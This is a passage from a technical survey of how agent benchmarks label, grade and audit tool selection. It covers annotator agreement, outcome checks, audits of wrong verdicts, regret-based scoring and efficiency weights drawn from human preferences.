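The largest of these annotation studies, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), asked people whether an agent should call a tool again or rely on an earlier result. An agent that looked up a share price three seconds ago can probably reuse it, but after three hours it should check again. Cheng and colleagues wrote and generated 1,864 conversations and made three versions of each, with different time gaps before the user's last question, for a total of 5,592 cases. At least five people judged each case.

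The annotators chose from four answers, which Cheng and colleagues scored from 0 to 3: answer directly, lean towards answering directly, lean towards calling the tool, and call the tool. A high average should therefore favour calling the tool, and the paper's appendix on training models confirms this. But the passage that reports the results reverses the scale, describing 1,112 cases with averages below 0.5 as favouring the tool and 1,904 with averages above 2.5 as favouring a direct answer. One of these descriptions must be a mistake, so it is unclear which answer was more common.

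Cheng and colleagues excluded every case with an average between 0.5 and 2.5, because the annotators were too uncertain. That left 3,016 cases, or 54%. They give the "overall" Krippendorff's alpha as 0.857 but don't say whether they calculated it before or after the exclusions.

Alpha could differ greatly depending on whether it was calculated before or after the unclear cases were dropped. Suppose five annotators answer yes or no on 100 cases. They agree unanimously on 54, half yes and half no, and split three to two on the other 46. Alpha over all 100 cases is about 0.45. If the researcher drops the split cases and recalculates, alpha rises to 1, although nobody has changed an answer. An alpha of 0.857 over all 5,592 cases would mean that people mostly agree about when information is out of date. The same figure over the 3,016 would be much weaker evidence of agreement, because Cheng and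 colleagues kept those cases for their clear answers.

The exclusion rule also doesn't distinguish annotators who share a doubt from annotators who disagree. If all five lean towards calling the tool, the average is 2 and the rule drops the case, even though they all agree. If four say to call the tool and one says to answer directly, the average is 2.4 and the rule drops that case too. If the fifth only leans towards answering directly, the average is 2.6 and the case stays.

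It is reasonable not to score an agent on cases where people can't say what it should do, but dropping those cases makes the right choice look clearer than it is. Anyone who saw only the remaining 3,016 cases would think people nearly always know whether to call a tool again, even though they were divided or unsure about 46% of the original cases. Builders who drop contested cases should report how many they dropped and calculate agreement on the full set.

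Cheng and colleagues also looked for careless annotators. They counted answers as inconsistent if someone wanted a new call after a short gap but not after a much longer one, and they threw out submissions with several such reversals. This filter is better targeted, because few sensible standards would produce that pattern.

Filtering examples by agreement can also hide a difference in standards that a clearer definition would settle. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting errors in answers based on tool results, keeps a test example only if at least two of three LLM judges accept its label. This filter removed 9.4% of the test examples. When people checked a sample of the dataset, they usually agreed on which words were at fault but disagreed about whether the agent had said too much or too little. Some counted an offer of further help as saying too much. A rule about such offers would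 resolve those cases without discarding any examples.

### Asking people about the tools themselves

Few studies appear to have several people label tool choice independently and report how often they agreed. Yang and colleagues come close with their benchmark of tools that need different levels of privilege. Two reviewers with experience in AI safety checked every scenario, which paired a request with six tools that two language models had already judged sufficient.

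Under the guidelines, annotators rated whether each tool could do all, part or none of the job. They were to rely on the tool's name and description and assume that the agent could call no other tool. A tool that bypassed a safety check still counted as able to do the job. This removes a likely source of disagreement, because annotators who disapprove of a risky tool have no reason to rate it lower. Rating each tool separately also lets annotators record a tie.

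The guidelines still leave some room for disagreement. In one example, a user wants to restore an earlier version of some software, and the guidelines allow either "partially" or "no" for a tool that only lists what is currently running. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements, and Yang and colleagues discarded the scenarios that failed the review, which left 544. They don't say how often the first two reviewers disagreed, so readers can't tell from the benchmark how contested it is whether a tool is sufficient.

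Future studies that ask about every tool will need to report more than raw agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark three tools in a catalogue of 100 as acceptable, but only one tool is on both lists. They agree on 96 of the 100 tools, because both rejected 95 and accepted one. Kappa is only 0.31, which better reflects how little their lists overlap.

### Combining the answers

A benchmark builder who has collected several answers still has to turn them into a ground truth. Suppose ten annotators each pick one tool for looking up tomorrow's weather in Paris. Four pick `get_forecast`, three `weather_outlook`, two `daily_weather` and one `my_weather`.

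Taking the most popular answer labels `get_forecast` as the only correct tool. Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 90% of the time, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. But voting hides ties between equally good tools. If three annotators choose at random among three such tools, at least two will match 78% of the time, so most tied requests will get a majority label by chance.

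When annotators apply different standards, the outcome of a vote depends on who the builder recruited. Granqvist and colleagues used majority votes and found that lenient readings of the rubric dominated the grades for staying within the agent's scope. They broke ties by taking the lowest grade. This is a cautious rule for grades, but it can't settle a tied vote between two forecast tools, because the tools aren't ranked from lowest to highest.

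In adjudication, the annotators discuss their differences or someone else decides. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, two annotators rated how successful each session was. The researchers averaged the two ratings unless they were more than 20 points apart, in which case the annotators agreed on a rating together. Two tools can't be averaged, but discussion can still reveal that someone misread a date or that a request has two meanings. An adjudicator who has to choose one tool will hide a tie, so the instructions should allow "both are acceptable" as a verdict.

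An accepted set deals with ties directly. For the Paris question it would contain `get_forecast`, `weather_outlook` and `daily_weather`, and whether `my_weather` belongs too would depend on the builder's standard. Builders would often need such sets if unlabelled alternatives are as common as Zhu and colleagues estimate. The builder has to remove mistakes first, or one careless annotator can add a useless tool to the set.

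The last option is to keep the whole distribution of answers (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%). Some researchers treat the disagreement that remains among careful annotators, called human label variation, as information to preserve. The distribution shows how contested a request was, which a single label or an accepted set does not. But it would be a poor scoring rule for tool selection. An agent that chose `weather_outlook` would get less credit than one that chose `get_forecast`, perhaps only because `get_forecast` came first on the annotators' list. An even split between `current_weather` and `get_forecast` could also mean that the request was vague, in which case it would be wrong to give each tool half credit.

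A distribution of annotators' judgments is easier to use when there are only two options. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on their data, they required the models to prefer the favoured response by a margin equal to the distance between the average score and 1.5, the midpoint of the scale. The margin is 1.5 when annotators are unanimous. When they are evenly divided, it is zero, so the model doesn't have to prefer either response.

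For tool selection, a builder can score agents against a set of accepted tools and publish each annotator's answers and reasons with it. Someone who cares about privacy could then remove `my_weather` from the set and rescore the agents without hiring new annotators.

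## Judging the choice by whether the task succeeded

A benchmark builder can avoid much of this labelling by scoring the outcome instead of the choice of tool. For example, the builder can check whether the user got the right forecast without asking annotators which forecast tool the agent should have called. Many benchmarks for longer tasks now rely on outcome checks. The builder can then give credit for any tool that works without listing the valid ones, but someone still has to define success and test for it correctly.

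### Why benchmarks began checking results

A single reference solution becomes harder to defend as tasks get longer. If a task takes ten steps and each step has two suitable tools, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, correct routes, even if the steps can happen in only one order. A benchmark that compares the agent's calls with one recorded route would reject the other 1,023. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded solutions, which average 9.8 steps, to confirm that each task can be solved and to diagnose failures, but never to decide whether an agent passes.

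Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal principle in *TIER*. They train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a formula gives better attempts higher rewards. They call a reward "trajectory-invariant" if it depends only on what can be verified from the attempt and its tools, not on how closely the attempt resembles a reference solution. Every valid route then earns the same reward, even if it takes independent steps in a different order or uses an equivalent tool. For the question about Paris, `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook` would earn the same reward.

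Their formula awards up to ten points, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attempt gets one point if it is well formed, up to three if the tool names, parameters and data types fit the tools' definitions, one if every call runs without an error, and five if the final answer is correct.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same small model with three rewards and tested it on tasks needing up to six calls. With TIER, it solved at least 90% of tasks at every length. With ToolRL, which rewards similarity to a reference solution, it solved 15% of two-call tasks and none that needed five or six. With a reward for only the format and the final answer, it solved 94% of single-call tasks but 1% of two-call tasks. This last result isn't evidence against using outcome checks in a test, because it is about training, where a model needs partial credit to learn from its failures.

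The TIER paper blames ToolRL's collapse on its penalty for valid alternatives, but another of the paper's experiments casts doubt on this. Without TIER's execution check, the model again solved 15% of two-call tasks and none of the longest ones, even though this version didn't use a reference solution. The principle that valid routes deserve equal credit doesn't depend on this result, but it's unclear how much harm the reference solutions did.

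### Four kinds of check

Suppose the user asks the agent to look up tomorrow's weather in Paris and add it to their calendar, and the forecast is 15°C with rain. A benchmark could check the result in four ways, each of which can accept a wrong result or reject a correct one.

| Check | What it examines | A good run it might fail | A bad run it might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The calendar afterwards | The agent titles the entry "Paris weather" and the check expects "Weather in Paris" | The agent adds the entry but also emails it to a stranger |
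| Required facts | Whether the reply gives 15°C and rain | The agent adds the entry and replies only that it has done so | The agent reports the forecast but never adds the entry |
| Text match | Whether the reply contains "15°C" | The agent writes "15 degrees" | The agent writes "It won't reach 15°C" |
| LLM judge | The record of the run, the reply or both | The judge's criteria include humidity, which the user didn't ask for | The agent claims to have added the entry and the judge believes it |

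τ-bench compares the final state of a database with an expected one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise builders who use this method to allow for every end state that a successful agent could reach, to include data that the agent should have left alone, and to make sure that trivial changes can't pass. τ-bench had a related weakness. In 38% of its airline tasks, the user wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is the same as the initial one. An agent that only returned empty replies passed all of these tasks. Its score of 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

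A state comparison also rarely detects a bad choice among tools that only read data. All five weather tools leave the calendar unchanged, so a bad choice among them affects the comparison only if it leads to a wrong entry. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in a call that changed data cut the odds of success on τ-bench by up to 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail tasks. The scoring method explains part of this, because a wrong change to the database will usually fail a test that compares databases.

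Each of the 1,000 tasks in MCP-Atlas has a list of factual claims that the answer should contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if its average score is at least 0.75. The agent can get the facts from any tool. The threshold is lenient, since an answer with three of four required facts passes even if the missing one is what the user most wanted.

Grading by text matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but an agent can easily pass without completing the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks were graded by checking the agent's response for text copied from the database. An agent could pass these tasks by printing the entire database, since that would include the expected text.

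An LLM judge can accept wording that the builder didn't foresee, but it makes its own errors. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". Judges also differ in strictness. When Bandi and colleagues had three models grade every MCP-Atlas run, the agents' scores varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge.

Some benchmarks combine several checks, including DynamicMCPBench and τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench.

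### How often the verdicts are wrong

Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, published in June 2026, is the most direct test of these methods on benchmarks for tool use. Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing the 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. The verdicts were wrong for 92 runs (18.5%), but the error rate differed widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Model tested | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
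|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (retail) | Database comparison and checks on the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks required facts | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Structure of the calls and simulated state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge applies generated criteria | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Neither fixed rules nor LLM judges were consistently more accurate. The two benchmarks that use judges had the second-lowest and the highest error rates, which suggests that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. Checking whether an answer contains a listed fact is a narrower job than deciding whether a whole run succeeded.

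BFCL's fixed rules often required too exact a match. Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected a set of 50 longer tasks in which the benchmark marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the final state differed from the expected one. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had done what the user asked, but their final state differed in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

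In one τ²-Bench task, the user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls correctly and the final database was correct, but it failed the task because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included flights the user was cancelling. Accepting more ways of writing the answer wouldn't have helped, because the benchmark's expected amount was wrong.

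Another agent passed after a user asked to return two orders and it transferred them to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the benchmark expected no changes to the database. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat this as a false positive, but they don't explain why the benchmark expected no changes. If the shop's rules didn't allow the returns, the transfer may have been the right response. If they did, the expected state was wrong, and an agent that processed both returns would have failed.

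The 18.5% is a rough estimate. Each benchmark was tested with only one model, and another model might trigger different errors. It is also unclear how the runs were chosen. According to the paper's methods section, annotators reviewed each "flagged" case, with no explanation of what led to a flag, but according to its results, all 496 were reviewed. The rate is too high if the sample favoured suspicious runs, and too low if the experts read only the flagged runs and assumed the rest were correct. Selection can't have inflated the figure for LiveMCPBench, because the audit covered all 95 of its tasks. The paper also lists the flight task under retail, which suggests some carelessness with the records.

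Two of the four researchers work for a company, CoreThink AI, and the paper presents a new benchmark as a better alternative to the four it criticizes, so they have a reason to find faults. But others have found similar ones. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs from five benchmarks that test agents on websites and desktop software. The benchmarks had marked all of these runs as failures, and the reviewers judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The rate of wrong verdicts varied from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records, to 5 of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench. The study looked only at failures, so its figures don't show how many passes were undeserved.

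Princeton's HAL project, which runs a leaderboard for agents, lists problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and offers a separate version with the other 26. Some of the answer keys required actions that the airline's policy forbids. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since accepted many corrections. Its *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, fixes wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks that outside auditors found, so the older error rates may not apply to it.

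All these reviewers asked whether the agent completed the task, not whether it picked the right tool. An expert who followed Vaghasiya and colleagues' instructions would therefore pass an agent that got the Paris forecast from `my_weather`, even though doing so exposed the user's location history.

### Running the same test 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings. The agent passed 55 of the 95 tasks in the worst run (57.9%) and 73 in the best (76.8%). The average pass rate was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

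Some of this variation comes from how the benchmark grades runs. For each task, a language model lists the key points that a successful run should cover, and a judge then compares the run with that list. The model writes a new list every time, so the same behaviour can be graded more strictly in one run than in the next. Each task also has steps written by people, but the software uses these only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge was also a smaller model than the benchmark's developers recommend.

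The agent also started from scratch each time, so its behaviour varied along with the grading. Live services may also have returned different results. To measure how much of the variation came from the judge, a researcher would have to save one set of runs and grade it repeatedly, first with the same key points and then with new ones.

The variation is large even for a test with only 95 tasks. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. If the agent always passed the same tasks and failed the others, it would be zero. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points suggests that many tasks could go either way, or that something affected many tasks at once in some runs, such as a service outage. Averaging all 23 runs reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points, but it wouldn't correct a systematic error, such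 as a judge that is always too lenient.

A fixed rule grades the same answer the same way every time, but the grade can still be wrong. The check for "1628" would fail the correct answer of $708 on every run. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a single fixed rule has no second rater to disagree with it, so its consistency doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

### Scoring the tool, the task and the outcome

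Vaghasiya and colleagues propose scoring the tool call, the task and the verified outcome separately, which would help to show where a run went wrong. An agent that called the right calendar tool but got a server error would pass on the tool call and fail on the other two. If it instead added the forecast to the calendar through an unexpected tool, it could fail on the tool call and pass on the others.

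The last two scores overlap, and the paper doesn't precisely define the boundary between them. The tool score also needs either a single label or a valid set, and each has its own problems.

Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, implements part of this plan. After each turn, a program checks facts about a simulated environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar has a new event. An LLM judge then grades qualities that a program can't easily check, such as how clearly the agent confirmed what it had done. The judge can't pass a run that failed a factual check. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records immediate successes separately from those that needed a repair.

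Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of the 420 results, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that the experts passed. This is encouraging, especially the absence of undeserved passes, but the experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. The tasks and models also differ from those in the audit, and Vaghasiya and colleagues say the results aren't a controlled comparison of the benchmarks.

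Even this small error rate distorts the comparison between models.

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

Sonnet 4.6 passed eight more tasks than GPT-4o mini by the benchmark's count, but only two more by the experts' count. The experts' count also moves MiniMax M3 from joint second place to joint first. The benchmark and the experts had few disagreements, but six involved GPT-4o mini and none involved Sonnet.

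### When errors change the ranking

The earlier error formula implies that a benchmark can score every agent wrongly and still rank them correctly, provided its error rates are the same for all of them. Terminal-Bench comes close to this. It gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer's command line, and an agent passes a task only if every test of the resulting state succeeds. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in version 2.0. Correcting the defects raised scores across 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the agents' order.

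They measured the change with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.958, which for 19 agents corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. Readers would have learned much the same from either version about which agents were generally strong, but the old one would have misled them about how often an agent could complete these tasks.

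According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine of the tasks had broken because an online resource they relied on had changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a task that asked for a database query in PostgreSQL but tested for Spark SQL, a different dialect. An agent that followed those instructions would fail however capable it was. Defects like these tend to lower all scores.

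Tight limits can affect some agents more than others. Buchanan and colleagues found that changing an OpenAI model's agent software lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. A task with too short a time limit would therefore penalize slow software more than fast software, even if both could have finished the job.

Scoring errors are more likely to distort the ranking when they depend on an agent's habits, because an agent can then move up through habits that don't help users. On τ-bench's impossible tasks, an agent gets credit for doing nothing. Text matching favours agents that list many possible answers, and comparison with a reference solution favours agents that happen to prefer the same tools as the solution's author.

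Rankings also change easily when scores are close. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite an earlier study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. The benchmark's tests accepted incorrect repairs on 5.2% of tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on which of three models was the judge. A correlation across a wide range of agents can hide these changes, because the weak agents stay at the bottom even when the order at the top is different.

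In a much larger audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found that flawed tasks do alter rankings. They had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of them and in 20.6% of the tasks that involve agents and tools. When they removed the flagged tasks, average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.6% and the order of models changed. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.958, which also reflects some changes in rank.

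The 25.7% counts problems that are only suspected. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditing agent found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently corrected, and 58% of its findings closely matched those corrections. Some of the rest were real problems that the maintainers had missed, but others may have been false alarms. Removing flagged tasks is also a weaker test than repairing them, because if those tasks were harder than average, scores would rise without them even if nothing was wrong with the scoring. *Auditing the Audit* describes five faults in audit software that can alter or reverse an audit's conclusions, including a planned change to the test that silently has no effect.

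### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose the agent never gives the user a forecast. It may have chosen `current_weather`, which can't provide one, chosen `get_forecast` but entered the wrong date, or called `daily_weather` correctly while the server was down. An outcome check records the same failure in all three cases, although the agent chose the wrong tool only in the first.

Bandi and colleagues automatically diagnose each failed MCP-Atlas run. Of about 6,900 failures by 20 models, they attribute 9.0% to the wrong tool, 6.9% to badly formed arguments, 10.5% to calling no tool at all and 10.3% to poor recovery from an error. They attribute the other 63.3% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results incorrectly. The success rate on these tasks therefore mostly measures things other than tool selection.

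The 9.0% doesn't measure how often agents choose badly. It leaves out every run that passed, even if the agent chose a poor tool and recovered. It also includes only one main cause per failure, so it may miss a wrong choice followed by a more serious mistake. And because the diagnosis draws on the recorded solution, it may treat a valid alternative as the cause of failure when the real mistake came later.

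Sometimes the benchmark's own tools are faulty. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 34 tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records, the software reports that each change was "executed successfully" but never changes a record. The grader checks for that message, so an agent can pass a task for updating a patient's record even though the record hasn't changed. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it.

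A defective tool can also make the grader fail runs that use a correct version of it. τ²-Bench has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description says that the line must be active, but the code that enforces this rule is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool and altered each one to suspend the line before adding data and reactivate it afterwards. The benchmark passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool. When they repaired the tool to refuse to add data to a suspended line, the benchmark failed all 1,120. Because they designed these sequences to trigger the fault, and none of the original solutions does so, the result shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

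A researcher can separate the three causes by replaying the failed step with one change at a time. If the same call works a few minutes later, the service was probably at fault. If it works only with a corrected date, the arguments were wrong. If the tool would have failed with any arguments but another tool works, the agent chose the wrong tool. The replay has to start from the same state as the original run, because an earlier action may have caused the error. The last comparison also requires knowing which other tools could have worked, so the researcher still needs the valid set.

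### When several tools succeed

A passed task is even weaker evidence of whether the agent chose the right tool. `get_forecast`, `weather_outlook` and `my_weather` can all lead to the same calendar entry and the same reply, so all four kinds of check could pass every run. An agent that always called `my_weather` would score as well as one that never did, even if one tool cost ten times as much as another, unless the benchmark counted cost as part of the outcome.

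Repeated runs can reveal differences in reliability between tools. If `daily_weather` is down more often than `get_forecast`, agents that prefer it will fail more tasks, unless they recover by trying another tool. To attribute the difference to the tool, a researcher would have to assign each tool to comparable requests, because an agent might use `daily_weather` mainly for harder questions. If both tools deliver the forecast every time, repeated runs won't show which one the user would have preferred.

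## Measuring whether a working tool was also an appropriate one

A benchmark has to measure something besides success to distinguish an agent that got the Paris forecast with `my_weather` from one that got it with `get_forecast`. Stated limits are the easiest to check. Price, delay and effort are harder because someone has to decide how much each one matters.

### Stated constraints and permissions

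If the user refuses to share their location history, a program can check the record of calls for the `location_history` argument. A builder can also test whether an agent responds to a constraint or obeys it by accident. Suppose one version of the instructions says the company pays for `get_forecast`, and another says it pays for `weather_outlook`. An agent that always calls `get_forecast` will be right in only one version.

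Dong and colleagues built paired tasks of this form, but the correct choice stayed the same in 85% of the pairs, so an agent that ignored the change could still score well unless the benchmark reported the other pairs separately. Ordinary requests are an even weaker test of whether a tool choice fits the circumstances. When Dong and colleagues removed the part of their tool-ranking system that adjusts for circumstances such as platform and access policy, its ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.072 in tests designed around those circumstances but by 0.020 on ordinary lists of tools.

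When a task has many constraints, builders often write a rubric, a list of conditions that a good run must meet. The ride-booking tasks in RideWay have 2 to 11 conditions each. Three language models grade every run against these conditions, and a run needs a pass from at least two of them. A person who regraded 75 runs agreed with the panel on 90.7%. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so if no condition mentions location history, a run won't fail for calling `my_weather`.

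Permissions are easy to compare when one tool needs everything another does and more, as `my_weather` does compared with `get_forecast`. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, all six tools in each scenario can do the job, so an agent never needs to start with a high-privilege one. The comparison is harder when one tool can read the user's email and another can read their files, because neither has strictly less access. The builder then has to decide which exposure is worse.

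### Regret

Regret puts a number on how far a choice fell short:

regret = value of the best available choice − value of the choice made

It is zero for the best tool and for any tool tied with it, so equally good tools need no special treatment.

To calculate it for the question about Paris, suppose the operator has measured what the tools' descriptions leave out. Forecasts from `get_forecast` and `my_weather` are within 2°C on 90% of days, and those from `weather_outlook` on 70%. A call costs 0.6 cents for `get_forecast`, 0.1 cents for `weather_outlook`, and nothing for `my_weather`. The operator scores price from 1 for a free call to 0 for a call that costs a cent. Privacy scores 1 if the tool takes only a place and a date, and 0 if it also takes the location history.

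| Tool | Accuracy | Price | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast` | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| `weather_outlook` | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| `my_weather` | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The value of a tool is the sum of its three scores, each multiplied by a weight. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.1 for price and 0.3 for privacy, `get_forecast` has a value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.88. The next table shows each tool's value with these weights and with two other sets.

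| Weights (accuracy, price, privacy) | `get_forecast` | `weather_outlook` | `my_weather` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | **0.88** | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | **0.85** |

Each set of weights has a different best tool. An agent that calls `get_forecast` has a regret of 0 under the first set and 0.14 under the other two. Whether it chose the best tool therefore depends on the priorities, and anyone can check the answer once those are stated.

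An agent that doesn't know the user's priorities could reasonably pick `weather_outlook`. Its regret is at most 0.07 in these three cases, compared with up to 0.14 for `get_forecast` and 0.24 for `my_weather`.

A weighted sum lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. In the last row, a free call outweighs the loss of privacy. If the user has refused to share their history, no saving should outweigh that refusal, so the builder should remove `my_weather` from the choices before calculating anything.

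The builder also has to judge the agent's choice by the tools it had available and what it could expect from them. A tool that the retriever never shortlisted wasn't an available choice. The 90% record of `get_forecast` is a better measure of its value than whether tomorrow's forecast is right, which would bring luck back into the score.

To measure these values, the builder has to find out what the other tools would have produced, using the same kind of trial runs as a test of equivalence. In a longer task, a different first tool may change every later step, so the agent has to finish the task from each starting choice, several times each because the agent's behaviour varies.

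### Weights taken from human preferences

Han and colleagues didn't choose the weights for RideWay's efficiency measure themselves. They estimated them from people's judgments about which of two successful runs was more efficient. The score for a run is

efficiency = success × 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

where success is 1 or 0. "Extra" means above the median number that people needed when they did the same task by hand. An agent that succeeds with two extra calls and one extra message to the customer scores 0.884² × 0.783, or 0.61.

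The two multipliers come from a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a scale. Under the model, each run has a penalty, and the bigger the difference between two runs' penalties, the more likely people are to prefer the run with the lower penalty. Han and colleagues fitted the model to 320 comparisons from 44 tasks. One extra message added about twice as much to the penalty as one extra tool call, presumably because the customer has to read and answer the message but never sees the call.

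The measure can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues kept for testing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, each succeeded in 88.1% of runs. The average score of successful runs was 0.80 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Opus 4.6. The order is uncertain with so few tasks. The 90% intervals for the models' overall scores, which count failures as zero, overlap (0.57 to 0.83 for GPT-5.5 and 0.50 to 0.71 for Opus 4.6).

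Han and colleagues' most prominent example, MiMo v2.5 Pro, is less convincing. It had the highest success rate of all 24 models, 87.4%, but ranked only tenth on efficiency. The success rate covers all 58 tasks, while the efficiency ranking covers only the 14 test tasks, on which MiMo succeeded 78.6% of the time. Dividing its efficiency score of 0.590 by that rate gives 0.75 for its successful runs, which is better than Opus 4.6. MiMo ranked low more because it failed some of those tasks than because it wasted effort.

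On new pairs of runs, the score agreed with people's preferences 78.7% of the time. Agreement was 90.6% when the runs differed in the number of messages, but no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. People preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 of those 22 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11.

Han and colleagues found that in all 11 pairs where people preferred the longer run, the extra calls were mostly useful checks or preserved something the customer wanted. In one task, the customer had asked for a non-smoking driver and then changed the time of the trip. The preferred run made ten tool calls and applied the request again to both bookings, while the other run made five and dropped the request. Both had passed the panel of judges, so the rubric-based grading had also missed the difference.

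A more basic limitation for tool selection is that the measure counts calls without regard to which tool the agent called. An agent that answered the question about Paris with one call to `my_weather` could get a perfect score. The measure also leaves out money, delay and safety.

### Testing whether a tool was needed

Removing a tool is a more direct way to find out whether it was worth using. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, built an agent that answers questions about images and videos using tools that outline objects, track them, read text and find moments in a video. Zhou then switched off one tool at a time. If the agent called the disabled tool, it got an empty result and had to rely on the others.

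Without the text reader, the agent's score fell by 2.1 points on questions about infographics and by 0.3 to 0.5 points on five other benchmarks. Without the object tracker, it fell by only 0.2 points on infographics but by 1.5 on a test of learning from videos. Zhou also measured a median delay of 1.42 seconds for the tracker and 0.39 seconds for the text reader, so on infographics the tracker adds more delay for less benefit.

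This test measures how hard a tool is to replace. If a builder switches off only `get_forecast` or only `weather_outlook`, the agent's score may not change, because the other still works. Both tools would then look unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them. The builder would have to switch off both at once to see that.

Zhou classifies about 84% of the test questions as needing a tool, yet removing any one tool never lowered a benchmark score by more than 2.1 points. Other tools probably made up for some of the losses. The classification is also generous. A question counts as needing the text reader if its answer appears as text in the image and masking that text changes the answer. This shows that the agent needs the text, but the model may be able to read it without the text reader.

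*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aimed to train a small vision model to use tools only when they help. It tested whether tools were needed by running the same model with and without them.

1. The model answers each question 16 times with its tools switched off. Questions that it gets right at most eight times go on to the next step.
2. The model tries each of these questions eight more times with the tools available, and may use them or not.
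3. A question gets the label "strong" if at least two correct attempts used a tool and at most one didn't. It gets the label "weak" if exactly one correct attempt used a tool.

This gave 8,460 strong and 6,481 weak questions. Mao and colleagues added 9,980 ordinary ones that the model usually answered correctly without tools. During training, the bonus for solving a question with tools was large for strong questions, smaller for weak ones and zero for ordinary ones. A version trained with the same bonus on every question did worse on all nine benchmarks, by up to 18.1 points, and performed more pointless operations, such as displaying an image again without changing it.

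Under this test, whether a tool is needed depends on the model as well as the question. A stronger model might read small print without the text reader that a weaker model needs. A benchmark that labels a tool call as necessary for every agent will penalize some agents for skipping a step they didn't need.

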